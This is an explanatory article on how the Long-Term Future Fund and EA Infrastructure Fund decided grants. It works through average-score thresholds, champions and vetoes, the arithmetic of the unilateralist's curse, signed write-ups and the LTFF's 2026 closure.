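# One manager's judgement or committee agreement: how the Long-Term Future Fund and EA Infrastructure Fund decide grants

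## The two funds and how a grant is decided

Effective Altruism Funds (EA Funds) makes grants with donations from the public. A donor picks one of four funds by cause, and that fund's small committee chooses the recipients. The project was started in 2017 by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. EA Funds split from CEA in 2020 and agreed in 2025 to merge back into it (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025, *EA Funds and CEA are merging*). "calebp" is the forum handle of Caleb Parikh, then the project lead of EA Funds.

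The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) could support anything that might improve humanity's long-run prospects, but in its last few years it dealt mostly with risks from advanced AI. Between 2017 and its closure in August 2026 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, or about $43,000 each on average. The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), formerly the EA Meta Fund, supports the effective altruism movement itself. Its beneficiaries include research groups that study how to do good more effectively and charities that raise money for other charities, according to EA Funds.

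Individual donors supplied much of the money. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) told donors in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had historically provided about 40% of its funding. The chairs of both funds had also taken jobs at Open Philanthropy. *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023) announced that the funds would separate from Open Philanthropy. Both chairs would step down, and Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grant with a match of two dollars for every dollar from the public, for six months and up to $3.5 million per fund. By 21 December 2023, the LTFF had used up its match, while the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) had drawn only $1.3 million.

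Almost nobody who chose grants did it for a living. In December 2020 the LTFF's five fund managers, Matt Wage, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal, were volunteers (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). The following March, *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Jonas_ and SamDeere, 2021) named three managers for the LTFF, with Bergal as chair, and three for the EAIF plus an acting chair. Guest managers also joined temporarily. LTFF managers generally worked three to ten hours a week on the fund, and in 2025 EA Funds still had only two full-time employees.

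This was partly deliberate. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), Parikh, who led the LTFF at the end, explained that the fund had relied on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work they wanted grantees to do. On this view, full-time grantmakers get through applications faster but have less chance to form deep opinions of their own about the field.

### One application, from assignment to payment

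In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published a list of fictional but representative applications, including one from a physics PhD student asking for $7,500 to spend four months moving into AI safety work.

The chair would assign that application to one fund manager, the primary evaluator (the LTFF's own term was "principal investigator"). At one stage the LTFF rejected about 40% of applications in an initial screening, before they reached this step. The primary evaluator reads the application closely and often interviews the applicant or sends questions. The evaluator may also read the student's earlier work, contact references or consult an outside expert. The evaluator then writes a short assessment and gives a score between -5 and +5. On the Animal Welfare Fund, a sister fund with the same scale, +5 meant the strongest possible endorsement and -5 meant that the grant would do significant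 harm.

Other managers may then add their own scores. Under the average-score rule, the application passes if the mean of all the scores reaches the funding threshold. The rule does not require a second manager to vote.

The threshold depended on the fund's bank balance. It was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023, then rose to 2.9 because donations were low and applications had improved in number and quality. The LTFF listed the physics student among the grants it would still make at 2.9. Managers mainly judged whether a grant belonged above or below the threshold, so they might give a clearly good application a 4 or a 5 without thinking hard about the difference.

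A grant with a passing average is only a recommendation until the fund's legal host has run due diligence and checked legal compliance. CEA has been the legal host in some years and Effective Ventures, the charity that housed both projects, in others. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh wrote that many of the grants the managers were most excited about had also created the most legal risk for CEA, such as grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and to work close to policy advocacy. Over time, Parikh began to limit what to consider because of CEA's operational constraints. A grant's champion, the manager who most wants it made, could therefore face a limit that the scores did not reflect.

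### From vetoes to a single reader

In its first round of 2019, before it adopted averaging, the LTFF settled on $923,150 of grants through a mixture of independent voting and discussion aimed at consensus. Members entered votes and suggested amounts in a shared spreadsheet, and any member could veto any recommendation. Formally, this was close to a consensus rule, under which a grant needs the agreement of all or nearly all of the committee. But the champion already had a recognised role, because the member most excited about a grant normally wrote the public reasons for it. Some of those write-ups were candid about how personal the judgement was. Habryka, who wrote many of them, warned that the arguments that had driven some of the decisions were not the most publicly defensible ones available.

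By December 2020 the managers were averaging scores from -5 to +5. One of them said publicly that month that the relatively lightweight process suited small grants but gave too little accountability for large ones. The same manager said the main obstacle to a bigger committee was the effort of coordinating more people. The Long-Term Future Fund was also open about practising hits-based giving. It accepted that many projects would fail, and it held renewals to a higher standard than first grants.

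In 2021 EA Funds extended several of the LTFF's practices to its other funds, including the EAIF. A primary evaluator began handling each EAIF application with input from one to three colleagues, whereas previously all the managers had reviewed every application. Managers also began scoring applications against a threshold, instead of ranking them by expected impact and funding them in order until the money ran out. A threshold lets managers judge an application when it arrives, without waiting for the rest of a round.

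In 2022, during an argument over policy grants, an LTFF manager said the fund's philosophy was generally to fund a project if at least one member was excited about it, and to set a high bar for vetoing a grant that someone else was championing. A colleague who had earlier urged more discretion for individual grantmakers asked whether this had always been so, and was told that the culture had always existed and that the colleague's criticism had helped build it into how decisions were made. Nobody gave a date on which it became a formal rule. The procedure the LTFF published in 2023 still averaged scores, with no separate veto.

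By then the committee had more work than it could handle. The LTFF received 211 applications in 2020 and funded 34 (16%), for about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 and funded 263 (30%), for about $9.1 million. Under Bergal the fund had replaced its three rounds a year with rolling applications, which brought in projects that other funders would have missed but also created a steady stream of separate deadlines. More applicants came to the LTFF after the collapse in November 2022 of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had financed a large philanthropic fund in the same field. Each decision also became harder, because there was less money elsewhere for anyone the fund turned down.

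Five managers who each work three to ten hours a week supply 15 to 50 hours between them. Over a year, that is roughly four to twelve hours for each application received in 2020, but only one to three for each of the 878, including interviews, write-ups and correspondence. Headcount changed often, so these figures are only an illustration. Still, five people could not have kept reading every application, because that would have meant 4,390 readings in a year.

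By 2023, most LTFF applications had one primary evaluator, with the chair as second reader. The chair spent more time on an application when its primary evaluator was new to the fund. Managers discussed grants with each other much less than before. Replies were still slow. The median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, and the mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days. Bergal also stopped requiring detailed payout reports, the public posts that listed grants and the reasons for them. One remedy under consideration was to turn the LTFF into a collection of independent regrantors, each presumably giving out money alone, but Bergal did not intend to push for such a large restructuring before stepping down as chair.

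### What averaging does to a champion

How much power the average-score rule gives to one enthusiastic manager depends mostly on how many other people vote. Suppose *n* managers vote and the threshold is *t*. The scores must add up to at least *nt*. A champion who gives the maximum supplies 5 of that, so the other *n* − 1 voters must supply *nt* − 5 between them, and their average must be at least

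(*nt* − 5) / (*n* − 1).

With a threshold of 2.5, the others' scores must average at least 1.875 if five people vote, 1.25 if three do, and 0 if two do. The table gives the same calculation for each threshold the LTFF used, counting an average equal to the threshold as a pass.

| Number of voters | Threshold 2.0 | Threshold 2.5 | Threshold 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.875 | 2.375 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.85 |
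| 2 | -1 | 0 | 0.8 |

*Average score needed from the other voters when a champion gives +5.*

On a full committee, a champion needs colleagues who mildly like the project. With only one other voter, that voter can be indifferent at a threshold of 2.5, and could be slightly opposed at the older threshold of 2.0. The shift to one manager plus the chair gave a champion more power, although the formula stayed the same. Raising the threshold to 2.9 reduced that power, but the reason was a shortage of money rather than a change in how far individual managers were trusted.

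Abstaining also has a different effect from voting 0. If one manager votes +5 and four others vote 0, the mean is 1 and the grant fails, but if those four abstain, the mean is 5 and it passes. A manager with no strong opinion can therefore decide the outcome by choosing between voting 0 and abstaining.

Having few voters also helps a grant's opponents. If one of five voters gives a -5, the other four must average 4.375 out of a possible 5 for the grant to reach the 2.5 threshold. With four voters, the other three must all give a 5. With three or fewer, the others cannot score high enough to save the grant, so a single -5 works as a veto even though the rule doesn't include one. When only the primary evaluator and the chair vote, any score below 0 from the chair stops a grant that the evaluator has scored +5.

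Three invented sets of scores show how much the average-score rule differs from the alternatives. Here, a manager who scores a grant 2.5 or above counts as supporting it. A majority rule needs support from more than half of the managers, a consensus rule needs support from all of them, and the last rule needs only a single +5.

| Scores | Mean | Average-score rule, threshold 2.5 | Majority rule | Consensus rule | Fund if one manager is excited |
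|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.6 | Funded | Rejected | Rejected | Funded |
| 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 | 2.2 | Rejected | Funded | Rejected | Rejected |
| 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected | Funded |

The first two rows show that averaging, unlike simple vote-counting, reflects how strongly managers feel. One manager's enthusiasm can get a grant funded even if four colleagues would each score it just below the threshold, while a project that three of the five would fund can be rejected. The third row shows that the LTFF's formal average-score rule gives a lone supporter less influence than its stated philosophy does. One member is excited and nobody objects, which is the case the 2022 description covers, but the average falls far short of the threshold.

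The third project might have done better under the vetoes of 2019. If members took silence as consent and vetoed only what they actively disliked, a grant with one 5 and four 0s would have passed, as would the other two in the table, since none of them has a negative score. This kind of veto system makes it hard to fund a project that one member hates but easy to fund one that most members feel nothing about. Averaging makes both hard to fund, at least when everyone votes.

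Managers could bring the formula into line with the philosophy by deferring to an excited colleague, giving a 2 where their own view was nearer 0, or by leaving the scoring to the people who cared. Leaving the scoring to others had become routine by 2023, at least partly because managers had no time to do otherwise. That year, the LTFF cautioned that a ranking by average score probably did not represent any individual manager's views very well.

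### Who runs the funds in late 2026

The LTFF no longer exists. Its managers announced on 11 August 2026 that they were stepping back, and EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, the same day. Parikh presented the closure as the managers' decision, while EA Funds' official notice, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, says that EA Funds chose to close the fund. Parikh's reason for retiring the name was that the LTFF's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, and a new team had not yet earned it. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, reasons similarly. It had relied on the LTFF for its own recommendations since 2023, but its donor page, *Transformative AI Fund*, says it will not rely on the successor in the same way before an evaluation, most likely in early 2027.

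Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, heads the new fund full-time. Loïc Watine has directed EA Funds since January 2026, and Parikh advises. The fund typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Neither that page nor the launch announcement contains a voting rule. At launch, EA Funds planned for Lundin to work with one associate, who had not yet been hired. If that is the whole grantmaking team, there are few judgements to average, and the new fund may depend on one person's judgement more than the LTFF did, though that person would have far more hours for each application.

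About a quarter of the LTFF's leftover money, roughly $1 million, seeded the new fund. The managers planned to distribute the rest mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka had recently started. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* now includes the results of a completed first round. Each evaluator ranks the projects, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and in what proportion, so the platform does not average scores against a threshold. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost according to how much each is giving away. A funder could in principle give all the weight to one trusted evaluator, which is closer to the LTFF's old philosophy than the LTFF's own scoring rule was.

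The averaging method may still be in use at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a separate fund where some former LTFF managers planned to continue part-time. *Our grantmaking process*, from a preview version of ARM Fund's website, describes the same sequence: a principal investigator scores the grant, colleagues can add their own scores, and the scores are averaged. The threshold is "likely set to between 2.5 and 3".

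The EAIF is still open, and in the spring of 2026 Watine began searching for a full-time head, arguing that part-time managers cannot set strategy, raise money from donors and keep applicants informed all at once. The job was still listed on the effective altruism *Opportunities Board* that summer, with a deadline of 11 August. Watine has left the fund's strategy, including which kinds of grants to prioritise, to the new head. In May, EA Funds listed a dozen managers outside its animal-welfare and global-health funds, several of whom also had employers elsewhere. The clearest public account of how the EAIF's managers vote dates from 2021 and describes a process with a primary evaluator, up to three colleagues and a score threshold.

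## Arguments for one manager's judgement and for committee agreement

### The case for champions

The argument for champions starts from the claim that grants differ enormously in value. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths with another that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both have the same expected value, which is the average result if a funder could make the same bet many times. So a funder that cares only about expected value should accept a long run of failures if the rare success is large enough. Coefficient Giving's examples include Katharine McCormick, who paid for research that led to the contraceptive pill when most of the medical establishment shunned it. These examples are all successes, and nobody keeps a similar list of research that was rightly shunned.

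The next premise is that the best opportunities often look doubtful to most reviewers. If a project has strong evidence, expert support and obvious appeal, somebody has probably funded it already. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF Filling Critical Ecosystem Gaps* makes a similar point about the LTFF's field, where many other funders want a long track record or avoid controversy. Some managers have backed projects they expected to disappoint. Buck Shlegeris recommended $30,000 for Rational Animations, a new YouTube channel, though he wrote that it would most likely never produce much strong content (Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, 2021).

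If both premises hold, a consensus rule blocks the grants that matter most, because somebody on the committee will nearly always have doubts about them. Coefficient Giving argues that if committees of seasoned professionals launched every startup, there would be many solid businesses and few breakthroughs. Helen Toner, who then worked at Open Philanthropy and was later an LTFF manager, explained in *Our Grantmaking So Far* that a funder can also act on more sophisticated reasoning if fewer people have to understand the case for each grant. Open Philanthropy's *Projects People and Processes* describes the ideal grantmaker as someone who decides as the organisation's leaders would if they had more expertise, context and time.

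Even if the best grants look doubtful, most grants that look doubtful may be bad, so this argument holds only if a champion's enthusiasm picks out the exceptions. Suppose a grant that everyone likes produces one unit of good, while a disputed grant produces 30 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The disputed grants that champions choose would average 1.5 units each if one in 20 succeeded, which is better than the committee's one unit, but only 0.6 if one in 50 succeeded. After 30 such grants, a fund would expect one or two successes at the higher rate and about one at the lower, so it could not tell from its own results which rate applied.

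### The December 2020 exchange about risk

Open Philanthropy used a 50/40/10 rule to limit how much its leaders deferred to program officers, the specialists who each lead the grants in one field. Toner added the rule to the account of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in March 2017. Senior staff had to understand and agree with the case for at least 50% of each officer's grantmaking. For at least 90%, they had to be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The 40% between these thresholds could go to grants that seemed plausible to them but had not persuaded them. The last 10% could go to grants that met neither condition, after basic checks for risks to Open Philanthropy and a much shorter approval process. In the original wording, the people who had to agree were Holden Karnofsky and Cari Tuna.

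Just after the Long-Term Future Fund's public question session in December 2020, Linch Zhang, who later became a manager of the fund, asked whether it had anything like the 50/40/10 rule. Zhang suspected that the managers were choosing grants they could easily justify to donors. None of the grants in the three 2020 reports looked obviously foolish to Zhang, who was moderately confident in disagreeing with only one. Zhang thought this was too safe for a fund that was supposed to find what ordinary donors would miss. The April 2019 grants had looked much stranger, and Zhang now thought that quite a few of the most suspicious-looking ones were good. Zhang encouraged the fund to take moderately more risk, and preferred something like the 50/40/10 rule, or a slightly bolder version, to full discretion for individual managers.

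Oliver Habryka agreed about the pressure, saying that it had pushed the fund towards safer grants and reduced the fund's expected value "by a lot". This was one reason Habryka had become less engaged with the fund. Habryka also called the departure of another manager, Alex Zhu, a great loss in this respect.

Adam Gleave reported no such pressure on their own votes. Gleave would have voted much the same way with their own money, though they were more careful about conflicts of interest when using the fund's. But Gleave admitted to having more conservative taste than some others in the field, and a manager who already prefers safer grants would not notice a push towards them. Gleave thought it was good for donors to be able to follow the fund's reasoning, partly for accountability, and suggested splitting the LTFF into one fund that relied on trust and another that was easier to check. The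 managers already passed some applications to private donors when a short public write-up could not explain the case for funding them.

Jonas Vollmer, who then ran EA Funds, defended the average-score rule, which let "an excited minority" make a grant that most of the committee would not have approved, if the others were not strongly against it. He called the rule near-optimal, but thought the fund might be slightly too risk-averse and could perhaps lower its threshold. Splitting the fund in two was tentatively on the agenda.

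The evidence on every side of this exchange was thin. Zhang was relying on memory and warned that it was far from perfect. In the same session, Vollmer said that some of the April 2019 grants had not been good, so two well-informed people drew different lessons from the same round. Gleave knew of no rejected application that had turned out really well, but had not looked systematically. The fund would also hear only about rejected projects that someone else had paid for. Gleave added that caution and pessimism can lead to the same decisions. A manager who starts out believing that most projects do nothing for the long-term future will reject many speculative ones, even if they do not dislike risk.

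Vollmer's answer did not quite meet Zhang's request either, because averaging, unlike a quota, does not guarantee that some grants can go ahead when only one person believes in them.

### The keenest of several judges

Vollmer also argued for committees on the grounds that several managers know more people, hold more varied opinions and make more robust decisions than a single decision-maker. But the work of coordinating them grows faster than the number of members, so Vollmer preferred adding new committees rather than enlarging an existing one.

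One reason to expect committee agreement to produce more robust decisions is a selection effect. If several people judge the same project and each makes mistakes, the one who likes it most has probably made the largest mistake in its favour. Relying on the most enthusiastic judge therefore leads a fund to overrate projects, even if no individual judge is biased.

Suppose five managers score two projects and the funding threshold is 2.5. The good project deserves a 3 and the poor one deserves a 1. Each manager is equally likely to score a project 2 points too low, exactly right or 2 points too high, regardless of the others' scores. The good project then gets a 1, 3 or 5 from each manager, and the poor one gets a -1, 1 or 3.

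| Rule | Poor project | Good project |
|---|---|---|
| One manager, chosen in advance, decides alone | 33% | 67% |
| Any one of the five can approve it | 87% | 99.6% |
| The five scores must average at least 2.5 | 2% | 79% |
| All five must score it at least 2.5 | 0.4% | 13% |

*Chance that each project gets a grant, in an invented example.*

A poor project with a one-in-three chance of gaining any single manager's support has an 87% chance, or 1 − (2/3)⁵, of gaining support from at least one of five. On average, the most favourable manager of the five overrates a project by about 1.7 points. Requiring consensus rejects most of the good projects. Averaging the five scores does well because high and low errors tend to cancel out.

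The example also shows why people who expect a few grants to produce most of the value might still prefer to let a single champion approve a grant. Suppose the fund receives ten poor applications for every good one. Compared with averaging, letting any manager approve a grant adds one good grant for every 41 extra poor ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how unequal the grants are. It clearly is if each good grant is worth hundreds of failures, and clearly isn't if the good grants are only somewhat better than the poor ones.

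The other assumption is that managers differ only because they make random mistakes. If one of them has followed an applicant's research for years and the other four have skimmed the form, the four zeros may reflect ignorance more than evidence. Averaging then gives the only informed score just a fifth of the weight. If all five rely on the same reference, they will make the same mistakes, and averaging will not cancel them.

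Besides wasting money, poor grants can do harm. Gleave said that the LTFF was deliberately cautious about possible harm because of the unilateralist's curse, the selection effect that arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody. Gleave estimated that this caution affected fewer than 10% of decisions, with a higher share in community building, biosecurity and policy. Asya Bergal gave the example of a large outreach project for high-school students that went badly and made parents distrust the next one. If grants can do this kind of harm, the 41 extra failures can no longer be counted as worth zero.

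Even funders that favour individual judgement make some allowance for overconfidence. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and accepts this as a practical reason to sometimes prefer a safer grant to a riskier one that looks better on paper. Its grant investigators forecast how likely their grants are to succeed and track how accurate the forecasts are.

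Open Philanthropy also used a committee where it thought a single officer could not provide enough oversight. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, last updated in 2019, describes a group of staff and outside advisers who set the size of grants to some of the largest organisations in the movement. Each member divided a fixed budget among the grantees, and the final grants were the averages of these allocations. Open Philanthropy chose averages over majority or consensus decisions to leave room for individual judgement. Averaging meant that one enthusiastic member always had some effect. If one of five members gave an organisation $1 million and the rest gave it nothing, it would get $200,000. Under the LTFF's threshold, the same opinions would produce no grant. Open Philanthropy replaced the committee with staff teams in February 2022.

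### What the managers disagreed about

In 2021 Max Daniel, an EAIF manager, said that large disagreements were not uncommon on the EAIF's committee, and that he expected at least as much disagreement between the two funds' managers. Sam Hilton, who worked on policy in the UK and posted as "weeatquince", asked why. Hilton suggested that if managers would routinely want to veto each other's grants, one fund might be making poor decisions. The managers might also need better tools for reaching consensus, or could learn something by finding exactly where they differed.

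Daniel thought that all the funds were generally making good decisions and that the judgements were hard, like hiring, predicting which startups will succeed or choosing which science to fund. Grants aimed at the distant future are harder still, because it can be unclear whether a project helps or harms. Daniel agreed that more discussion and better ways of combining opinions could improve decisions, but the managers had very little time for either. Daniel leaned towards less discussion and less pooling of views. But some LTFF managers and Vollmer had found discussion very helpful, and Daniel was puzzled about why their experience differed.

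Some of the disagreement may have been about minimum standards, since two managers can hold the same opinion of a project and still vote differently if one sets a higher standard. In the spring of 2021 the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund made 26 grants from 58 applications, not counting those it dismissed at once. Daniel wrote that the most important uncertainty in many of these decisions was how good a grant had to be in absolute terms, and could imagine a reasonable strategy under which the fund would have made at least a few more.

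In September 2023 Zhang, by then an LTFF manager, described the disagreements in more detail. Managers disagreed about projects that might do either great good or serious harm, and about research that one of them found exciting and another thought useless. Sometimes a champion believed from an inside view (a detailed personal model of the project) that it could make an enormous difference, and colleagues did not. Sometimes nobody held such a view, and managers differed over how much weight to give the applicant's useful past work or good endorsements. A colleague added that managers disagreed more often about work with a less direct route to impact, such as some governance work, outreach and forecasting, than about technical AI research.

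They also argued about pay. The LTFF's usual policy was to offer about 70% of what a grantee could earn elsewhere. For a graduate student in computer science, that could be far more than universities normally pay. This might look strange and break academic norms, but paying students the normal amount would give them less than other grantees whose work might be less valuable.

The selection effect applies to only some of these disputes. Some are about questions that have an answer, even if nobody knows it yet, such as whether a line of research will lead anywhere. Several opinions can correct one another on these. Other disputes are largely about values, such as whether fairness between grantees matters more than academic custom. Averaging the managers' scores settles such a dispute for the time being, but there are no errors for the average to cancel out.

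### Policy grants and the outside veto

Hilton returned to the subject in 2022, complaining publicly that the LTFF invited applications for policy work but rarely funded it. Hilton had applied to the fund and knew of five policy applications it had rejected. They came from a person at an established think tank, three groups that wanted to start think tanks and one that planned a mass campaign. All had seemed competent, and one later got money from FTX. The fund had published only one grant for influencing policy, from 2019, and told Hilton of at least one more. Several applicants reported unhelpful feedback, including that the fund had wanted to support a project but an anonymous person had vetoed it. Hilton acknowledged that the evidence was circumstantial. Five rejections known to one applicant are not enough to calculate a rejection rate, and the fund rejected most applications of every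 kind.

Bergal accepted part of the criticism. The fund regularly supported policy research, but set a much higher bar for projects that dealt directly with policymakers. Bergal could think of three such grants in the previous year, two of them to new projects. Bergal often relied heavily on the advice of people who already worked in policy, because they knew more than the managers and a clumsy project could damage their work. Such a project could make an issue partisan, give officials a bad impression or fill a role that a better group might then hesitate to take on.

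Hilton worried that if several such people can each stop a grant, and they object to different things, the effective bar may be far higher than any one of them would set. If each expert would veto 20% of projects, independently of the others, then 80% of projects survive one expert, 64% survive two, and 33% survive five. If the experts all object to the same projects, 80% survive however many experts the fund asks. Bergal's own remark that people in policy disagreed surprisingly often about which projects were good suggests that their objections were closer to independent than identical.

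Habryka replied that the managers' high bar for vetoes made the problem Hilton raised unlikely, but Hilton was concerned about outside experts. Habryka said the fund rarely asked more than one or two, which makes the severe version of the problem unlikely. But Habryka also said the fund probably would not make a grant in policy or biological risk if the expert's view was negative, and conceded that it might consult more experts about policy than about other subjects. So an outside adviser with no vote could have more power to stop a policy grant than a manager had under the fund's stated philosophy.

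Another participant, who knew the processes of at least three grantmakers in the movement, thought that they overrated the danger. The participant argued that policymaking already involves so many competing lobbies, officials and think tanks that a bad proposal is hard to enact, and that one more small group would hardly crowd out others. The participant added that grantmakers almost never estimated the harm of doing nothing. In reply, Bergal could not remember any rejected project that had seemed to offer a very large benefit. If that is right, these projects failed mainly because nobody championed them, rather than because of the veto.

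Whether a manager champions a project depends on who the managers are and who reads the application. Habryka reported probably being the manager most sceptical of policy work, but Bergal, who assigned applications as chair, had made Habryka the primary evaluator for almost none of the policy ones. Another critic observed that the four managers on the fund's website all had computer science degrees and no policy experience, but the page was out of date. The fund had by then added Rebecca Kagan, who had worked in federal agencies, think tanks and political campaigns. Even if a fund supports whatever excites one manager, it can still neglect a whole field if no manager knows it well enough to get excited.

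### Budgets instead of votes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work, gives champions more power than the LTFF's scoring rule did. Its recommenders estimate how valuable each further dollar would be to each applicant. Software then allocates the money in small steps, sending each recommender's share to the applicant for whom that recommender values the next dollar most. Indifferent colleagues do not lower an applicant's score, so one strong supporter can be enough to get it funded.

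The selection effect remains, but a recommender who sends money to a weak project has less left for a strong one, and so has a reason to compare favourites before backing them. An LTFF manager could give ten projects a 5 without giving anything up.

Independent regrantors rely even more on one person's judgement, because each has a budget and no committee to persuade. This saves a lot of time, and the budget also makes regrantors choose among their favourites. But an applicant whom four regrantors reject can go to a fifth, who may not know about the other four. If the fifth wrongly funds a research project, the mistake mostly wastes the grant money, but wrongly funding a policy campaign may also harm people who had no say in the decision. Open Philanthropy's 10% allowance was a compromise between these concerns. Program officers did not have to persuade senior staff that a grant was good,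 but the grant still had to pass a basic check for risk.

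## Signed write-ups, recorded dissent and accountability

When a committee approves a grant mainly because one manager is enthusiastic about it, an explanation in the whole committee's name can mislead donors. "We found the project promising" might describe one strong opinion and four indifferent ones. A signed write-up shows donors whose judgement they are relying on, and its author can admit doubts that a committee would probably edit out.

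The Long-Term Future Fund published 23 signed write-ups in April 2019. The member most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote its summary, so donors could roughly estimate how much of the round depended on each person.

| Fund manager | Write-ups | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | 15 | $649,000 |
| Matt Wage | 4 | $166,250 |
| Alex Zhu | 3 | $90,000 |
| Helen Toner | 1 | $17,900 |

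Matt Fallshaw, the fifth member, signed none of the write-ups. Habryka's write-ups covered 70% of the money, but that share probably overstates Habryka's influence, because authorship also depended on who had time to write.

Habryka explained in the comments how the committee voted. Members first scored the applications from -5 to +5, then discussed each one that at least one member liked. Almost every grant ended up with at least two fairly strong supporters. But some members disliked this process, and Habryka thought it favoured projects that everyone found vaguely good and nobody found exciting. Partway through, the committee switched to personal budgets. Each member could propose grants worth 15% of the available money, mostly at their own discretion unless a colleague vetoed them. Each also proposed grants for a separate 45%, and the committee added these up until the money ran out.

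With five shares of 15%, individual members could have directed 75% of the money, but the switch to personal budgets added one grant and removed another. The members had already discussed the applications at length before the switch, so the small difference is weak evidence of what would have happened with personal budgets from the start.

Habryka recommended the largest grant, $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning, even though his signed write-up argued that CFAR might be past its best. Its founding staff had left, and the remaining staff did not seem excited by the introductory workshops that Habryka valued most. But CFAR had skipped its autumn fundraiser after mistakes involving a panel it had set up to handle community disputes, and without a grant it might have had to lay people off. Not every signed write-up was this detailed. Wage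 explained a $40,000 grant in two sentences, citing the applicant's past work and recommendations from several trusted people.

### The olympiad books

The most disputed recommendation was $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to contestants at two mathematics olympiads. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the book, a fan fiction of about 2,000 pages, to teach scientific reasoning through its plot. The organisers of the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad would hand out about 650 sets as prizes, each costing up to $43.

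Habryka argued that the book changes how people think, that olympiad contestants are a good audience for it, and that the team could carry out the project. The first claim rested partly on Habryka's own judgement of what the book teaches and partly on the fact that many leading people in the community, including some of the fund's managers, had joined after reading it. The second kind of evidence is weaker than it looks, because readers who disliked the book would not have joined. Habryka thought contestants were a promising audience because they were very able and had not yet made major life decisions. Habryka considered the team the weakest part of the argument, having never met Yagudin or received a strong endorsement of him, but the team was working with two groups that had carried out similar projects.

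A commenter named Morgan made the fullest case against the grant. Morgan saw no evidence that it was among the best ways to spend $28,000 on the long-term future. Morgan argued that books about effective altruism would be cheaper and more relevant for recruitment, and that teaching reasoning to olympiad contestants was unnecessary because they were already good at it. Morgan also thought the grant would put off newcomers who had heard that effective altruists rely on careful evidence.

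Habryka replied that recruitment was not the aim, and that trying to persuade teenagers to join a movement would be wrong. The olympiad organisers had read this book and wanted to give it away, and they probably would not have wanted to give away the alternatives. Habryka also thought that talented mathematicians often lacked the kind of judgement the book is meant to teach.

Underlying this, Morgan and Habryka disagreed about whether a grant needs a strong public case before the fund makes it. Morgan wanted each grant to meet a public standard of evidence, or at least of strong reasoning. Habryka thought grantmakers should fund whatever they believe is most effective, even if they cannot easily communicate their evidence, and then work hard to explain their decisions and find counterarguments. On this view, outsiders have reason to question a grant with a weak public case, but the fund should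 not necessarily reject it.

Several other commenters thought a booklet of the first chapters would be less intimidating than four hardbacks. Habryka answered that a full set made a better prize and that people could lend it to friends. Another commenter thought the fund should have either refused the grant or made it privately, because publishing it was bad publicity. If funders made such grants privately, donors would see the least about the grants they are most likely to question.

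Sharing reasons can also correct mistakes. The EA Hotel offered nearly free lodging in Blackpool to people working on effective altruism projects, and Habryka had criticised it for seeking press coverage. Its founder, Greg, replied that the hotel had never sought media attention and had turned down about 20 requests. Habryka accepted that the criticism was mostly false and published the exchange.

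### Objections from colleagues

None of the 23 write-ups lists the votes or names a fund manager who opposed the grant. Most of the doubts in them are the author's own. One exception came from Nicole Ross, who was outside the committee and worked on a separate grants programme at CEA. She had considered funding a residential research camp, but she and Habryka agreed that the LTFF would fund it instead and that the write-up would include her concerns, such as the risk of misconduct among people living together.

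This gap caused confusion when the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked why it had not received a grant. Habryka posted his personal reservations, and Seth Baum, who ran the institute, answered them at length. Habryka then explained that he was only one of five voters and had himself recommended the application. It would have been more useful for Baum to answer the other members' doubts, but they had not written them up.

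Two years later, the EA Infrastructure Fund (2021) arranged its May report by manager. In it, Max Daniel explained a $25,000 grant he had championed for Tony Morley's *Human Progress for Beginners*, a children's book about how the world has been getting better. He went further than the LTFF's write-ups had by including his colleagues' objections and his answers to them. One reader, who was strongly sceptical at first, was especially grateful for the explanation of this grant.

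Recorded dissent is useful even to donors who never read the original debate. Once a project's outcome is known, donors can give more weight in future to a colleague who correctly predicted how it would fail, or to the grant's champion if it succeeded. If a write-up includes only the champion's own doubts, donors can assess the champion's judgement but not the colleagues'. Neither fund appears to have required managers to record their colleagues' objections, so whether donors learned of a disagreement depended on who wrote the report.

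### Who answers for a grant

The managers' recommendations still needed CEA's approval. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants worth $875,150 in its final record, two fewer than the managers had recommended. One of the missing grants was for the olympiad books, which a private donor paid for before CEA had decided.

The other was $20,000 for Lauren Lee, a former CFAR instructor recovering from burnout who wanted to help others avoid it. The request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, but CEA declined it as outside the fund's historical scope, and a private donor paid for that too. Later in 2019, a donor also covered a second $150,000 grant to CFAR while CEA's board was still discussing its concerns.

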